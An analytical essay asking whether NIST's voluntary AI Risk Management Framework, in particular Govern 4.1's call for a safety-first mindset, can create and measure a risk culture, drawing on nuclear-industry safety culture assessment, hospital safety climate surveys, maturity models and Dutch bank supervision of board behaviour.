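# Whether a Voluntary Framework Can Instil and Measure a Safety-First Risk Culture

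## What does the NIST framework ask for, and what is a risk culture?

The AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) is a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Congress had directed the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. In its *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST offers the framework to organisations of every size and sector.

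Most of the framework covers what can go wrong with AI systems, how to test them, and what to do about the results. A smaller part concerns the people who build and run them. In Govern 4.1, NIST asks organisations to foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset". Nuclear operators, airlines, oil companies, hospitals and banks have wanted something similar from their staff for decades, and call it safety culture or risk culture. Their experience bears on whether anyone can measure such a mindset, whether managers can deliberately create it, and whether following a framework produces the mindset or only documents that describe it.

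### The framework and its status

The core of the framework consists of four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and the resulting risks, Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers the response to what the tests find. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides each function into categories and subcategories, with nineteen subcategories under Govern, and treats Govern as running through the other three. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for every subcategory.

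The framework is voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to borrow as many or as few suggestions from its Playbook as suit them, describing it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". Adopting the framework does not bring a certificate. RockCyber, a firm that publishes guidance on AI governance, points companies that want a certifiable system to a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. So no outsider has to judge whether an adopter has met Govern 4.1.

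NIST is revising version 1.0 and has not yet published a replacement. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name, although NIST now calls the field "super intelligence" or SI. The White House's instruction does not cover the wording of Govern 4.1, which will probably survive. Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, seems more likely to be cut. If the drafters remove the whole category, risk culture could also lose the Playbook's advice, under Govern 3.1, that staff should be able to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal".

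### Govern 4.1 and its suggested actions

The heading of Govern 4 describes teams "committed to a culture that considers and communicates AI risk". Govern 4.1 calls for policies and practices that foster a safety-first mindset in the design, development, deployment and use of AI systems, to minimise potential harm. Govern 4.2 calls on teams to document the risks and possible impacts of their technology and to communicate about them more widely, for instance through impact assessments that inform a decision to proceed or stop. Govern 4.3 calls for practices that make it possible to test AI systems, identify incidents and share information about them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) shows that, after a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, the agency still listed incident information sharing among its areas for future work.

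NIST's *Govern*, the part of the Playbook that deals with this function, contains five suggested actions for Govern 4.1.

One is a policy that brings in oversight functions (legal, compliance and risk management) from the start of system design. Elsewhere in the Playbook, NIST argues that people who can question decisions early can correct risks before they "become ingrained". Such a policy can name the functions and the stage at which they join, but NIST does not specify what they may do after joining, such as whether they can hold up a project.

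Another is a policy that promotes effective challenge, a term from bank supervision. In NIST's usage, experts question the main choices that developers make when they design and build a system, and have enough authority in the organisation to get those choices changed. The Playbook lists three mechanisms: model audits, red-teaming and "three lines of defense". Their stated purpose is to reduce workplace risks such as groupthink. In red-teaming, outside experts, or staff independent of the developers, attack a system under stress to find how it fails. With three lines of defense, separate teams are responsible for development, risk management and auditing. NIST concedes that this separation may be impractical for a small organisation, whose leaders can cultivate a risk culture by other means.

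NIST also suggests policies that "incentivize safety-first mindset and general critical thinking". This suggestion is the closest to the wording of Govern 4.1 and among the vaguest. NIST gives no example of an incentive and does not mention pay, promotion or how to treat a manager who misses a launch date for a safety reason.

The next suggestion is whistleblower protection for insiders who report "perceived serious problems" with AI systems. The word "perceived" suggests that protection should not depend on the insider being right. The last suggestion is a policy to integrate a "harm and risk prevention mindset" throughout the life of a system, which nearly restates Govern 4.1.

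Four of the five suggestions open with the words "Establish policies", and whistleblower protections ordinarily take the form of a policy too. A company could therefore complete the list by writing documents, without any engineer working differently. Govern 4.1 does call for policies *and practices*, and NIST warns that its actions are not a checklist, so an organisation with only documents would fall short of the item as worded. But the Playbook gives little help in distinguishing policies from practices. Of the five questions it offers for documenting Govern 4.1, three are about whether something is documented: development and testing, training manuals, and procedures for reporting incidents and near-misses. Only one is about conduct, specifically whether information-sharing practices are "widely followed". The Measure function does not fill this gap, because NIST directs it at the validity,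 security, privacy and bias of AI systems, not at the organisation that built them.

NIST expects the mindset to develop after the structures are in place, with senior leaders setting the tone. Once an organisation has set up the structures, processes and teams of the Govern function, NIST writes, it "should benefit from a purpose-driven culture focused on risk understanding and management". The passage cites no study to support this causal claim, but much of the evidence from other industries is relevant to whether it is true.

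### Safety culture, risk culture and safety climate

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster and expanded on it in 1988. People in the industry adopted the term before agreeing on its meaning. By 1991 the panel acknowledged this and the lack of guidance on how to assess safety culture. It set out to provide a definition and guidance in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4.

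INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The panel divided this into a framework of policies, responsibilities, training, resources and rewards, which management supplies, and the response of staff at all levels. It described a good response as a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before a task, a worker with a questioning attitude considers what could go wrong, whether he or she knows enough to proceed, and what to do if a fault occurs. This is similar to NIST's "critical thinking". In INSAG-4's terms, the Playbook's five suggestions all belong to management's framework, while the mindset that Govern 4.1 calls for belongs to the staff's response.

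The panel recognized this difficulty and wrote that good practices are essential but not sufficient "if applied mechanically". It expected every reader in the industry to object, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of detailed questions for self-examination. The panel was also more concrete than NIST about incentives. It said that rewards at a plant should not encourage high output at the expense of safety, and that punishment for errors should not lead staff to conceal them.

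The two documents also differ on what it means to put safety first. For INSAG, safety overrides the demands of production and project schedules when they conflict. NIST does not define "safety-first", and elsewhere its framework lets each organisation's leaders set its risk tolerance, the level and type of risk they will accept. A developer with a high risk tolerance could claim both a safety-first mindset and a fast launch schedule without contradicting the text of Govern 4.1.

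People continued to disagree about how to define safety culture after INSAG-4. Seven years later, the IAEA (1998) found the INSAG-4 definition widely known but its practical applications poorly summarised. A later IAEA wording, which appears in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, adds "behaviors" to the characteristics and attitudes. The National Academies in the United States cite an estimate that more than 2,250 papers had referred to safety culture by 2009. Yet *What is safety culture?*, a page from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, still reports no universal definition or model, and its examples range from "a safety ethic" to "the way we do things around here". As a result, one assessor can ask staff about their attitudes while another watches what they do, and both can report a finding about "safety culture" even though they examined different things.

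For comparing industries, safety culture can be defined as the shared assumptions and habits that decide how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily work. Risk culture is the banking counterpart, meaning shared norms about noticing, discussing and taking risk. It includes taking risk because a bank makes money by taking risks and cannot aim simply to avoid them. NIST uses "risk culture" next to "safety-first" in the Playbook's entry for Govern 4.1 without defining it, so the entry draws on both traditions. Safety climate is narrower than safety culture: it is what employees say, at one point in time, about the priority that safety receives, and it is the part of culture that a questionnaire can capture.

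### Schein's three levels

The usual account of how these things fit together is organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's. In *The Three Levels of Culture*, Schein (2010) sorts the contents of a culture by how visible they are to an observer. The most visible are artefacts, which include buildings, dress, rituals, organisation charts, charters, published lists of values and observed behaviour. Less visible are espoused beliefs and values, the principles members give when asked why they act as they do. The least visible are basic underlying assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they find any other conduct inconceivable. Schein considers these assumptions the essence of the culture. He counts climate among the artefacts, as a product of the assumptions and not a substitute for them.

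Schein calls artefacts "easy to observe but difficult to decipher". Egyptians and Mayans both built pyramids, but the Egyptians used them as tombs, while the Mayans used them as temples as well. Espoused values can mislead too, because many organisations profess one thing and reward another. His example is Hewlett-Packard, which espoused teamwork and consensus while engineers in its computer division learned that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

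Most of the Playbook's suggestions address the surface levels of culture. A written policy is an artefact, and the principle it states is an espoused value. In the table below, only the left-hand column comes from NIST. The other two columns illustrate what an adopter could show a visitor and what staff would have to believe for the policy to matter.

| Suggested action | What an adopter can show | What staff would have to take for granted |
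|---|---|---|
| Oversight functions from the start of design | A procedure that puts legal and risk staff on each project | Their objections are part of the work |
| Effective challenge | An audit schedule, a red-team report | A sound objection can stop a launch |
| Incentives for a safety-first mindset | A clause in the promotion rules | Delay for a safety reason does a career no harm |
| Whistleblower protections | A policy and a reporting channel | Colleagues who used the channel came to no harm |
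| Harm prevention throughout the lifecycle | A statement of principle, a review at each stage | Looking for harm is everyone's job |

Schein also describes how a belief moves from the middle level to the bottom one. A leader proposes a way of doing something, which the group at first sees as only the leader's opinion. If the group tries it and members together see it keep working, they gradually forget that it was ever in doubt. Safety beliefs are harder to confirm this way, because success is often an accident that did not happen. Where results cannot test a belief, according to Schein, a group may still come to hold it through social validation, as members reinforce one another. If he is right, whether a group comes to believe in a safety-first policy will probably depend much more on what colleagues see approved and punished after it takes effect than on how it is worded.

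### Measuring, changing, and the part a framework plays

Three separate questions about safety culture each need their own kind of evidence: whether anyone can measure it, whether anyone can change it on purpose, and whether a voluntary framework does either. People who write about safety culture often combine these questions. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, for example, describes a single model that organisations are supposed to use to set goals, make changes and measure progress.

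INSAG and Schein disagree about how to measure culture. The nuclear panel started from the view that intangible attitudes "lead naturally to tangible manifestations", which an assessor can use as indicators. Schein thinks it "especially dangerous" to infer assumptions from artefacts alone, because observers project their own reactions onto what they see. He recommends talking to insiders, looking for places where conduct conflicts with professed values, and then finding out what drives the conduct. That takes time and does not produce a score. Anyone who does offer a score has to show that it correlates with something beyond the answers on a form, such as later accidents or losses.

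Whether managers can change a culture is a separate question from whether anyone can measure it. INSAG was fairly confident that they can, since it held that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management". Schein calls basic assumptions extremely difficult to change, because questioning them makes people anxious and defensive. A document in the library of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, similarly places the most powerful barriers to change beneath the surface level of written documents and stated values. It would help to compare organisations that went through a programme with similar ones that did not, over time.

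Even if culture can be measured and changed, a voluntary framework may not do either. A new chief executive or a serious accident might change habits that a published guideline would not. The top layer of INSAG's scheme was law, with regulators who had the powers, staff and funding to oversee the plants. NIST has adopted a similar aim without that layer. To credit the framework with an effect, a researcher would need to find that adopters behave differently from comparable organisations that did not adopt it. Even then, the difference could be due to selection, because the organisations most willing to adopt a voluntary safety framework may be those that already cared about safety and behaved well before adopting it.

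## How do high-hazard industries assess safety culture?

Assessors need a description of a healthy safety culture to compare an organisation against. For years American nuclear plants had two such descriptions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, described safety culture as a set of principles for leaders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used different terms in its inspections. According to INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012), having both descriptions "created confusion within operating organizations". NRC staff and the industry agreed on a common language in a series of public workshops that ended in January 2013.

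### The nuclear industry's list of traits

INPO defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that puts safety ahead of competing priorities, and it lists ten. Individuals should be personally accountable, have a questioning attitude and communicate with a focus on safety. Managers should be accountable as leaders, make sound decisions and respect staff. The other four traits concern the organisation's systems: continuous learning, finding and fixing problems, an environment in which people can raise concerns, and well-controlled work processes.

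Each trait has more specific attributes. One attribute of decision-making, "conservative bias", requires those who want to proceed to show that the action is safe, rather than requiring those who want to stop it to show that it is unsafe. A similar rule would give "safety-first" in Govern 4.1 the definite meaning it lacks.

The regulator's own list, in NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, has nine traits and omits decision-making. The 2011 statement covers plant operators, their suppliers and other holders of NRC licences. The commissioners were most interested in how people behave when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. But the statement is not a regulation, and NRC tells companies in a brochure that it "does not monitor or trend the traits". Inspectors check compliance with the technical rules. When they find a failure, they consider whether a weakness in one of the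 traits contributed to it.

### How an assessment team works

The NRC carries out its own full assessment mainly at plants whose performance has already fallen badly. By then, its inspectors can usually read an assessment by people who work for neither the plant nor its owner.

The NRC procedure, last revised in April 2025, starts from the failures that prompted the inspection. The team chooses questions to investigate that are relevant to those failures, with at least one for every trait. At least two assessors, working independently, must examine each trait using at least two methods. The NRC treats agreement between methods as a sign that a finding is valid, and agreement between assessors as a sign that it is reliable. These checks are sensible but don't prove that a finding is correct, since staff who have rehearsed their answers could mislead both interviewers.

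Many of the documents that assessors read concern money and careers. Assessors request a sample of performance reviews, the documents used to set managers' pay, and a year of minutes from budget and senior management meetings. They look for signs of what the company rewards, such as how often annual reviews mention a person's decisions about nuclear safety.

The team picks interviewees at random from staff lists. It aims to speak to about 20% of workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the failures, about 10% in other major groups, and every group head. Many of the questions are about incidents rather than opinions. Assessors ask whether the person has stopped a job in the past year, how the supervisor reacted, and whether the person would do it again. Some interviews take place in focus groups lasting 90 to 120 minutes. If a supervisor joins a workers' group, assessors ask the supervisor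 to leave. The NRC advises against focus groups for sensitive topics, or where people worry about confidentiality.

Observers sit in on shift handovers, job briefings and meetings with a checklist of no more than 15 items. They record, for example, whether anyone challenged the leader's assumptions, or whether a superior responded to a concern without becoming defensive. They first watch several activities together and compare their checklists, so that they agree on what counts as a "yes". If observation is the main evidence on a trait, they then plan to watch at least 25 activities in a week.

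McKenna (2023), in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*, recounts that the NRC's commissioners told staff in 2004 to rely on inspectors' observations and other existing indicators, and not to survey plant employees. The NRC team does not run its own survey, but inspectors do check any survey that the plant has run. They check whether its designers tested the questions first, whether managers were in the room, and whether employees trust the results. One drawback of surveys that the NRC lists is that "Managers can be strongly influenced by statistics."

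The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, includes a questionnaire among the methods for plants that assess themselves. Its *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) recommends a team of typically 8 to 12 people, including at least one safety culture specialist. The table draws on the strengths and limits that the IAEA and the NRC describe.

| Method | What assessors can learn | What they can miss |
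|---|---|---|
| Survey | How views differ between groups and levels, and over time | The reasons behind the answers; the views of people who did not reply |
| Interviews and focus groups | How people explain decisions, and which subjects they avoid | Views that people will not voice to a stranger or in front of colleagues |
| Observation | What people do in the course of real work | Rare situations, and how people behave when nobody is watching |
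| Document review | What the organisation intends, measures and rewards | Whether anyone follows the documents |

The IAEA tells the team to analyse the results of each method separately before combining them, so that an early impression from the survey does not bias its analysis of the interviews. The team then looks for recurring themes and for places where the methods' results differ. It must write down what the culture is like before comparing that description with what the culture should be, because, according to the IAEA, assessors who start with the ideal tend to see it, or its absence, everywhere.

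Disagreements between methods are often the most useful result. Suppose that 90% of a plant's staff agree in a survey that anyone may stop unsafe work. Interviewers ask for examples from the past year and hear none. Observers watch 25 job briefings, and nobody questions a plan. The bonus scheme pays managers for keeping shutdowns short. The staff probably know the rule but do not use it, which the survey alone would not have shown. It is also possible that nothing needed stopping that year.

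McKenna, an NRC branch chief, reported on a staff team's review of data from 2007 to 2021. The team judged the assessments highly effective at explaining what had gone wrong at plants already in serious trouble. At plants with better records, inspectors could spot possible weaknesses, but the agency sometimes could not get the operator to act before performance fell. Because the agency was reviewing its own programme, this criticism deserves more weight than the praise. As one option, the team suggested assessing culture at every plant every two or three years. In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC later announced changes that together cut routine inspection hours by 38%, citing the industry's improved performance. Inspectors will probably have fewer chances to notice when a plant's culture starts to decline.

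### Safety climate questionnaires

Trained assessors are expensive, so most organisations use a questionnaire instead. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in a 1980 study of factory workers. Workers learn how much safety matters by watching what managers do when it competes with other goals, and researchers can ask them what they have learned.

American hospitals assess patient safety culture with a survey from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). According to AHRQ's *SOPS® Hospital Survey*, thousands of hospitals in the United States and abroad have used it since 2004. The current version, from 2019, has 40 items. AHRQ groups 32 of them into ten composite measures, each covering one aspect of safety culture.

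Staff answer on five-point scales. One item reads "Staff in this unit work longer hours than is best for patient care", with answers from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". In another, AHRQ asks how often "staff are afraid to ask questions when something does not seem right", with answers from "Never" to "Always". Answers of "Strongly agree" to the first or "Always" to the second indicate a problem. Designers mix such items with positive ones partly to catch people who tick the same column throughout.

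AHRQ's *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, Version 2.0 User's Guide* (2019) explains how to calculate a "percent positive" score for each item. For a positively worded item, the score is the share of respondents who chose one of the two most favourable answers, such as "Agree" or "Strongly agree". For a negatively worded item, it is the share who chose answers such as "Disagree" or "Strongly disagree", or "Never" or "Rarely". If 13 of 20 nurses say that colleagues are "Never" or "Rarely" afraid to ask questions, the unit scores 65% on that item. The score for a composite is the average of its item scores.

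Percentages are easy to explain to a hospital board, but they discard information. A nurse who answers "Sometimes" and one who answers "Always" both count as not positive, though "Always" describes a far more dangerous ward. Hospitals can also compare themselves with others through a national database. HASC's *June 1 to 19 share your SOPS hospital survey results* (2026), a notice from a Californian hospital association, invited hospitals to submit their data voluntarily. An above-average score is therefore relative to hospitals that volunteered, which may differ from hospitals in general.

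Researchers also disagree on what a safety climate questionnaire should contain. *Safety Climate in High Safety Maturity Organisations* reports that the many existing scales have not produced a common set of dimensions or items. A score of 70% on one questionnaire therefore cannot be compared with 70% on another.

### From individual answers to a group score

Climate is supposed to be shared, so before averaging a team's answers a researcher should check that its members agree. The usual check is an index that Lawrence James, Robert Demaree and Gerrit Wolf proposed in 1984:

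r = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answering)

Variance measures how far answers spread around their average. If everyone gives the same answer, the observed variance is zero and r is 1. If the answers are as scattered as random ones, r is 0.

Suppose five team members answer 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 on a five-point item. Their mean is 4. The distances from the mean are 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. Dividing by one less than the number of people gives a sample variance of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If people chose at random, each of the five answers would be equally likely and the mean would be 3. The squared distances would then be 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, giving a variance of 2. The team's level of agreement is therefore r = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Many researchers accept 0.70 or more as enough agreement to use the team's mean, though that threshold is a convention.

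The index depends heavily on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. Few employees give their employer the lowest marks, even when they answer carelessly. If careless respondents spread themselves evenly over 3, 4 and 5 only, the random variance falls to about 0.67, and the same five answers produce an agreement of just 0.25. A researcher who assumes that all five answers are equally likely may therefore mistake a reluctance to give low marks for agreement. A team can also score a perfect 1 and be wrong, for example if all five members believe that a faulty safety valve works.

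The choice of group matters as much as the formula. A company might have two teams of four, one answering 4, 4, 5 and 5 (mean 4.5) and the other 2, 2, 3 and 3 (mean 2.5). The company's mean of 3.5 looks mediocre but not alarming, and it describes neither team. Agreement is about 0.83 within each team but only about 0.29 across all eight people, which suggests that the company has no single climate to report.

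Safety climate can differ between work groups in the same company. Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, surveyed 53 work groups in one manufacturing company, asking about supervisors' actions rather than company policy. Members of the same group tended to give similar answers, but answers differed between groups. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, measured climate at both the company and group levels. The two broadly matched, but groups in the same company still varied because supervisors had discretion over how to apply company procedures. The company's climate was related to workers' safety behaviour only through the climate of their own group.

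That last finding matters for anyone who hopes to create a safety-first mindset by writing a policy. Most workers receive a procedure as instructions from their supervisor, who may tell them to skip a step when the work is late. A survey that reports only a company-wide average will miss this, so it should report results by team wherever teams are large enough to protect people's anonymity.

### Whether a survey can capture culture

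Anthropologists and other researchers who study organisations from the inside have a more basic objection, which is that people cannot report the core of their culture on a form if, as Schein holds, that core is what they take for granted. A questionnaire also imposes its designer's categories. Engineers who think of a recurring alarm as normal will not mention it when asked about "reporting hazards", because they do not see it as a hazard. The Dutch safety researcher Frank Guldenmund argued in 2007 that questionnaires reveal attitudes and aspirations at best, not the core of a culture. The IAEA partly agrees, and tells assessors to analyse what people say in interviews rather than treat it as a finished explanation.

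Survey researchers reply that they set out to measure climate, not the whole of culture. Employees can usually say whether their supervisor ignores safety rules near a deadline, even though they may be unable to state their deepest assumptions. An anthropologist might need months to understand one department and would produce a description that nobody can compare with next year's. A questionnaire reaches everyone in a week, lets people answer anonymously and shows where teams differ. Researchers can also test its scores against later accidents, which is hard to do with an anthropologist's notes.

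The reply succeeds if users keep to the modest claim, but in practice they often do not, partly because of the labels. AHRQ calls its product a survey of "patient safety culture", although it describes the survey as measuring staff *perceptions* of that culture. A manager who reads "culture: 72%" may think no further assessment is needed. INPO advises leaders to measure often and look at trends rather than absolute values, which is a reasonable compromise. Even a rising trend needs careful interpretation, though, because staff who know that their managers want a better score can answer more favourably.

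### Maturity ladders

Managers often want to know how far they have to go, so some researchers have developed scales of types or stages. The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hoard information for personal advantage and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, they keep to their own departments and tend to ignore whoever brings bad news. In a generative one, they look for bad news and train people to report it.

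The psychologist Patrick Hudson, who worked with the oil company Shell, extended this into five steps:

- Pathological: people care mainly about not getting caught.
- Reactive: they take safety seriously after each accident.
- Calculative: they have systems and collect plenty of data, and they trust that these have the hazards under control.
- Proactive: they look for problems that have not yet caused harm.
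- Generative: safety is part of how everyone works, and people stay wary even when things go well.

To use the ladder, a company gives staff short descriptions of what each step looks like in areas such as incident investigation or contractor management. Staff choose the description that fits the company best, then discuss why managers and workers chose differently. The method is cheap, and the discussion may be more useful than the rating.

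As a measure, the ladder assumes that every organisation climbs the same steps in the same order and that each higher step is safer. To show this, researchers would have to follow many companies for years and record both their steps and their accidents. Hudson's scheme grew mainly out of practical work with the oil industry rather than such studies. The IAEA describes improvement in safety culture as "a non-linear process" and expects departments to have their own subcultures, so a company could be proactive in its control room and reactive in its workshop. Executives may also treat reaching the top step as the end of the work, which is close to the complacency that Hudson wanted to cure.

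The calculative step is nonetheless useful for judging frameworks, because an organisation could carry out most of the Playbook's suggestions without rising above it.

### High reliability and normal accidents

All these methods rest on the assumption that a better culture makes a hazardous operation safer. The strongest support for this came from studies of organisations with remarkably good safety records. From the mid-1980s, Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent long periods on US Navy aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. On a carrier's deck, a young crew with high turnover launches and recovers jets within metres of fuel and weapons. The researchers found that several people checked the same thing, that even a junior sailor could halt a landing, and that when the pace rose, authority passed from the senior officer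 to whoever knew most about the problem.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) advises managers to adopt five habits of high-reliability organisations: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to daily operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise. It includes questionnaires that managers can use to audit their own organisations.

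The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies no culture would be enough to prevent disaster. He meant systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads to the next part before anyone can intervene. In such systems, which Perrow believed included Three Mile Island, he argued that small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster. Extra safety devices may make this worse by adding more parts that can interact.

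Perrow thought that good management could not solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite things. Tight coupling leaves no time for debate, so people must be drilled to follow a central plan, but complexity produces events the plan does not cover, so the people on the spot must think for themselves. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both, and favoured abandoning nuclear power. The Berkeley group believed it had watched aircraft carrier crews do both, following the hierarchy in quiet periods and deferring to expertise in busy ones.

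In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the US military's control of nuclear weapons. If discipline, money and backup systems can prevent accidents anywhere, they should have done so there, but Sagan found a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to jets armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun, before an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan also found that units often concealed or explained away their mistakes, which left others little to learn from.

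No nuclear weapon went off by accident, and both sides can cite this in their favour. A believer in high reliability would say the officer on the runway shows that the safeguards worked, while Sagan sees a safety system that produced the danger and a good deal of luck in avoiding an accident. La Porte replied in 1994 that his group had never claimed that organisations could abolish accidents, only that some have far fewer than one would expect. The remaining disagreement is over how much culture can reduce the risk, and the evidence on this is weak. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so they could not tell which habits made the difference.

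Sagan's cases show that an organisation can be strongly committed to safety and still have hazards that nobody in it has noticed. Two plants with identical culture scores may run very different risks if one has a simpler design or more time to recover from a mistake. Culture assessors therefore need to work with engineers, and a high score does not remove the need to analyse the technology.

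## How do bank supervisors assess risk culture?

Before 2008, bank supervisors paid little attention to culture. They checked whether a bank had enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to repay depositors, and whether it had the right committees and controls. Some of the banks that governments rescued in the financial crisis had met the capital rules shortly beforehand. In 2015, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, published *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a handbook for supervisors in other countries. It concludes that the way directors behaved was more at fault than the governance structures they worked within.

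The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, called weak risk culture "a root cause of the global financial crisis" in its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014). This was a judgement rather than a measured result. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) also lists heavy borrowing, loosely regulated lenders, pay schemes that rewarded risk, and banks that had grown too big to fail as causes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points to new financial products that gave people a reason and a way to hide risk. Governments can tackle several of these causes by changing the rules on borrowing or pay, without examining culture.

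### The Financial Stability Board's four indicators

The FSB described four indicators of a sound risk culture in a consultation draft, FSB's *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013):

- Tone from the top: directors and senior managers act on the values they profess, and check whether the rest of the bank does too.
- Accountability: employees at every level understand the bank's approach to risk and know that they will have to answer for the risks they take.
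- Effective challenge: people can express a range of views and question current practices before the bank decides.
- Incentives: pay, promotion and other rewards support the conduct that the bank says it wants.

The final version has the same four indicators, except that "effective challenge" became "effective communication and challenge", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014).

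The draft is more useful when it lists specific things supervisors can check: how quickly managers fix problems that auditors have raised, whether anyone questions an unusually profitable part of the business, and whether the bank's succession planning limits dominant personalities. It also suggests that outside directors could bring experience from health care or nuclear energy, where work usually requires a sound risk culture.

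The FSB did not attach scores to the indicators or define a target culture, but it told supervisors to consider how willing a bank is to document its risk culture. A bank could therefore earn some credit for the documentation itself, as with NIST's Playbook. The difference is that the FSB expected supervisors to check the documents against everything else they learned from examining the bank.

### The Dutch method

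The Dutch central bank began examining behaviour and culture in 2010, before the FSB issued its guidance. Conley and colleagues report that the bank recruited four organisational psychologists, two specialists in managing change and two lawyers with banking experience.

Examiners start by reading the bank's papers and choosing one important decision, such as an acquisition or a new product. They then use the minutes and the scenarios the board considered to reconstruct how it made that decision. Starting with a specific decision makes sense because a director can easily describe the board as open to dissent, but will find it harder to say who objected to a particular takeover and what happened next. The examiners also meet the directors to explain the process and to acknowledge that it is awkward to ask for openness when the bank cannot refuse to be supervised.

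Directors next assess themselves by answering questions about, for example, how reflective they are. Some have instead sent a curriculum vitae or a letter saying they did not understand the questions, but the team generally insists that they complete the self-assessment.

DNB treats interviews as the core of the method. Examiners ask each person what their formal role in the decision was and what they actually did. They also listen for odd or repeated words. On one board, directors kept mentioning "respect", so the examiners asked every director what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still getting to know each other and were too polite to criticise one another plainly, and they classed this as a risk. Examiners can also survey employees throughout the organisation, for instance about whether managers act according to its core values.

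Late in the process, two examiners usually sit in on a board meeting. They largely ignore the topic and record who speaks, for how long, whom the chair lets speak and how others react. Directors may behave better than usual in front of a regulator. The chief executive of the insurer Aegon told a Dutch magazine that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting", but he had little way of knowing how his colleagues would have behaved without observers. The examiners use the meeting to check what they have already learned and do not draw major conclusions from it alone.

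Each examiner first sorts the evidence individually. The team then accepts a pattern only if several methods point to it. A finding describes how a group behaves, for example that a chief executive dominates and the other directors defer. Colleagues from outside the inspection and staff from the Dutch financial markets regulator question the findings. The team then rates the risk red, orange or green, and a second round of questioning follows.

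The examiners present the findings to the board in person, because they believe directors are more likely to change after a difficult conversation than after reading a report. With a green rating, they mostly confirm what is going well. With an orange one, they explain a risk the directors may not have recognised and expect them to work on it. A red rating leads to formal action and quick changes. Some directors have lost their jobs.

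By 2015 the Dutch central bank had carried out 54 examinations, at insurers and pension funds as well as banks. More than half of the boards it assessed had serious problems with their culture. The supervisors often chose institutions that already worried them, so this share cannot be generalised to all Dutch boards. A later count in FINSIA, an Australian finance association's publication, put the total at about 100 examinations, carried out by a team of 13.

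It is much less clear whether the examinations make banks safer. Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 supervisors, executives and advisers and found that the reception was generally positive, but they judged the tangible effect unproven. They also doubted that the method would work as well in larger banking systems with a different business culture.

### Whether the findings are subjective

One objection is that another team might examine the same board and reach a different conclusion. One banker told Conley and colleagues that unskilled people with these tools could "create a monster". Another thought the central bank should assess its own culture first. Supervisors also disagree about what culture is, according to Starling Insights, and some worry that judging values turns supervision into moral judgement.

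Examiners may also find whatever they expect to find. Paradigm Risk Consulting's *To boldly supervise* (2014), a response to the FSB's draft, opens with the philosopher Karl Popper's warning that uncritical people look for confirmations and find them. For example, an examiner who believes dominant chief executives are dangerous may mistake ordinary decisiveness for dominance.

The Dutch supervisors admit that professional judgement is always partly subjective, but argue that perceptions matter because people act on them. A director who believes that objecting is pointless will stay silent, even if the chief executive would have listened. To limit their own bias, the supervisors combine several methods and have colleagues with different backgrounds challenge the results. They say they look only for patterns of behaviour that create risk and do not prescribe a correct culture.

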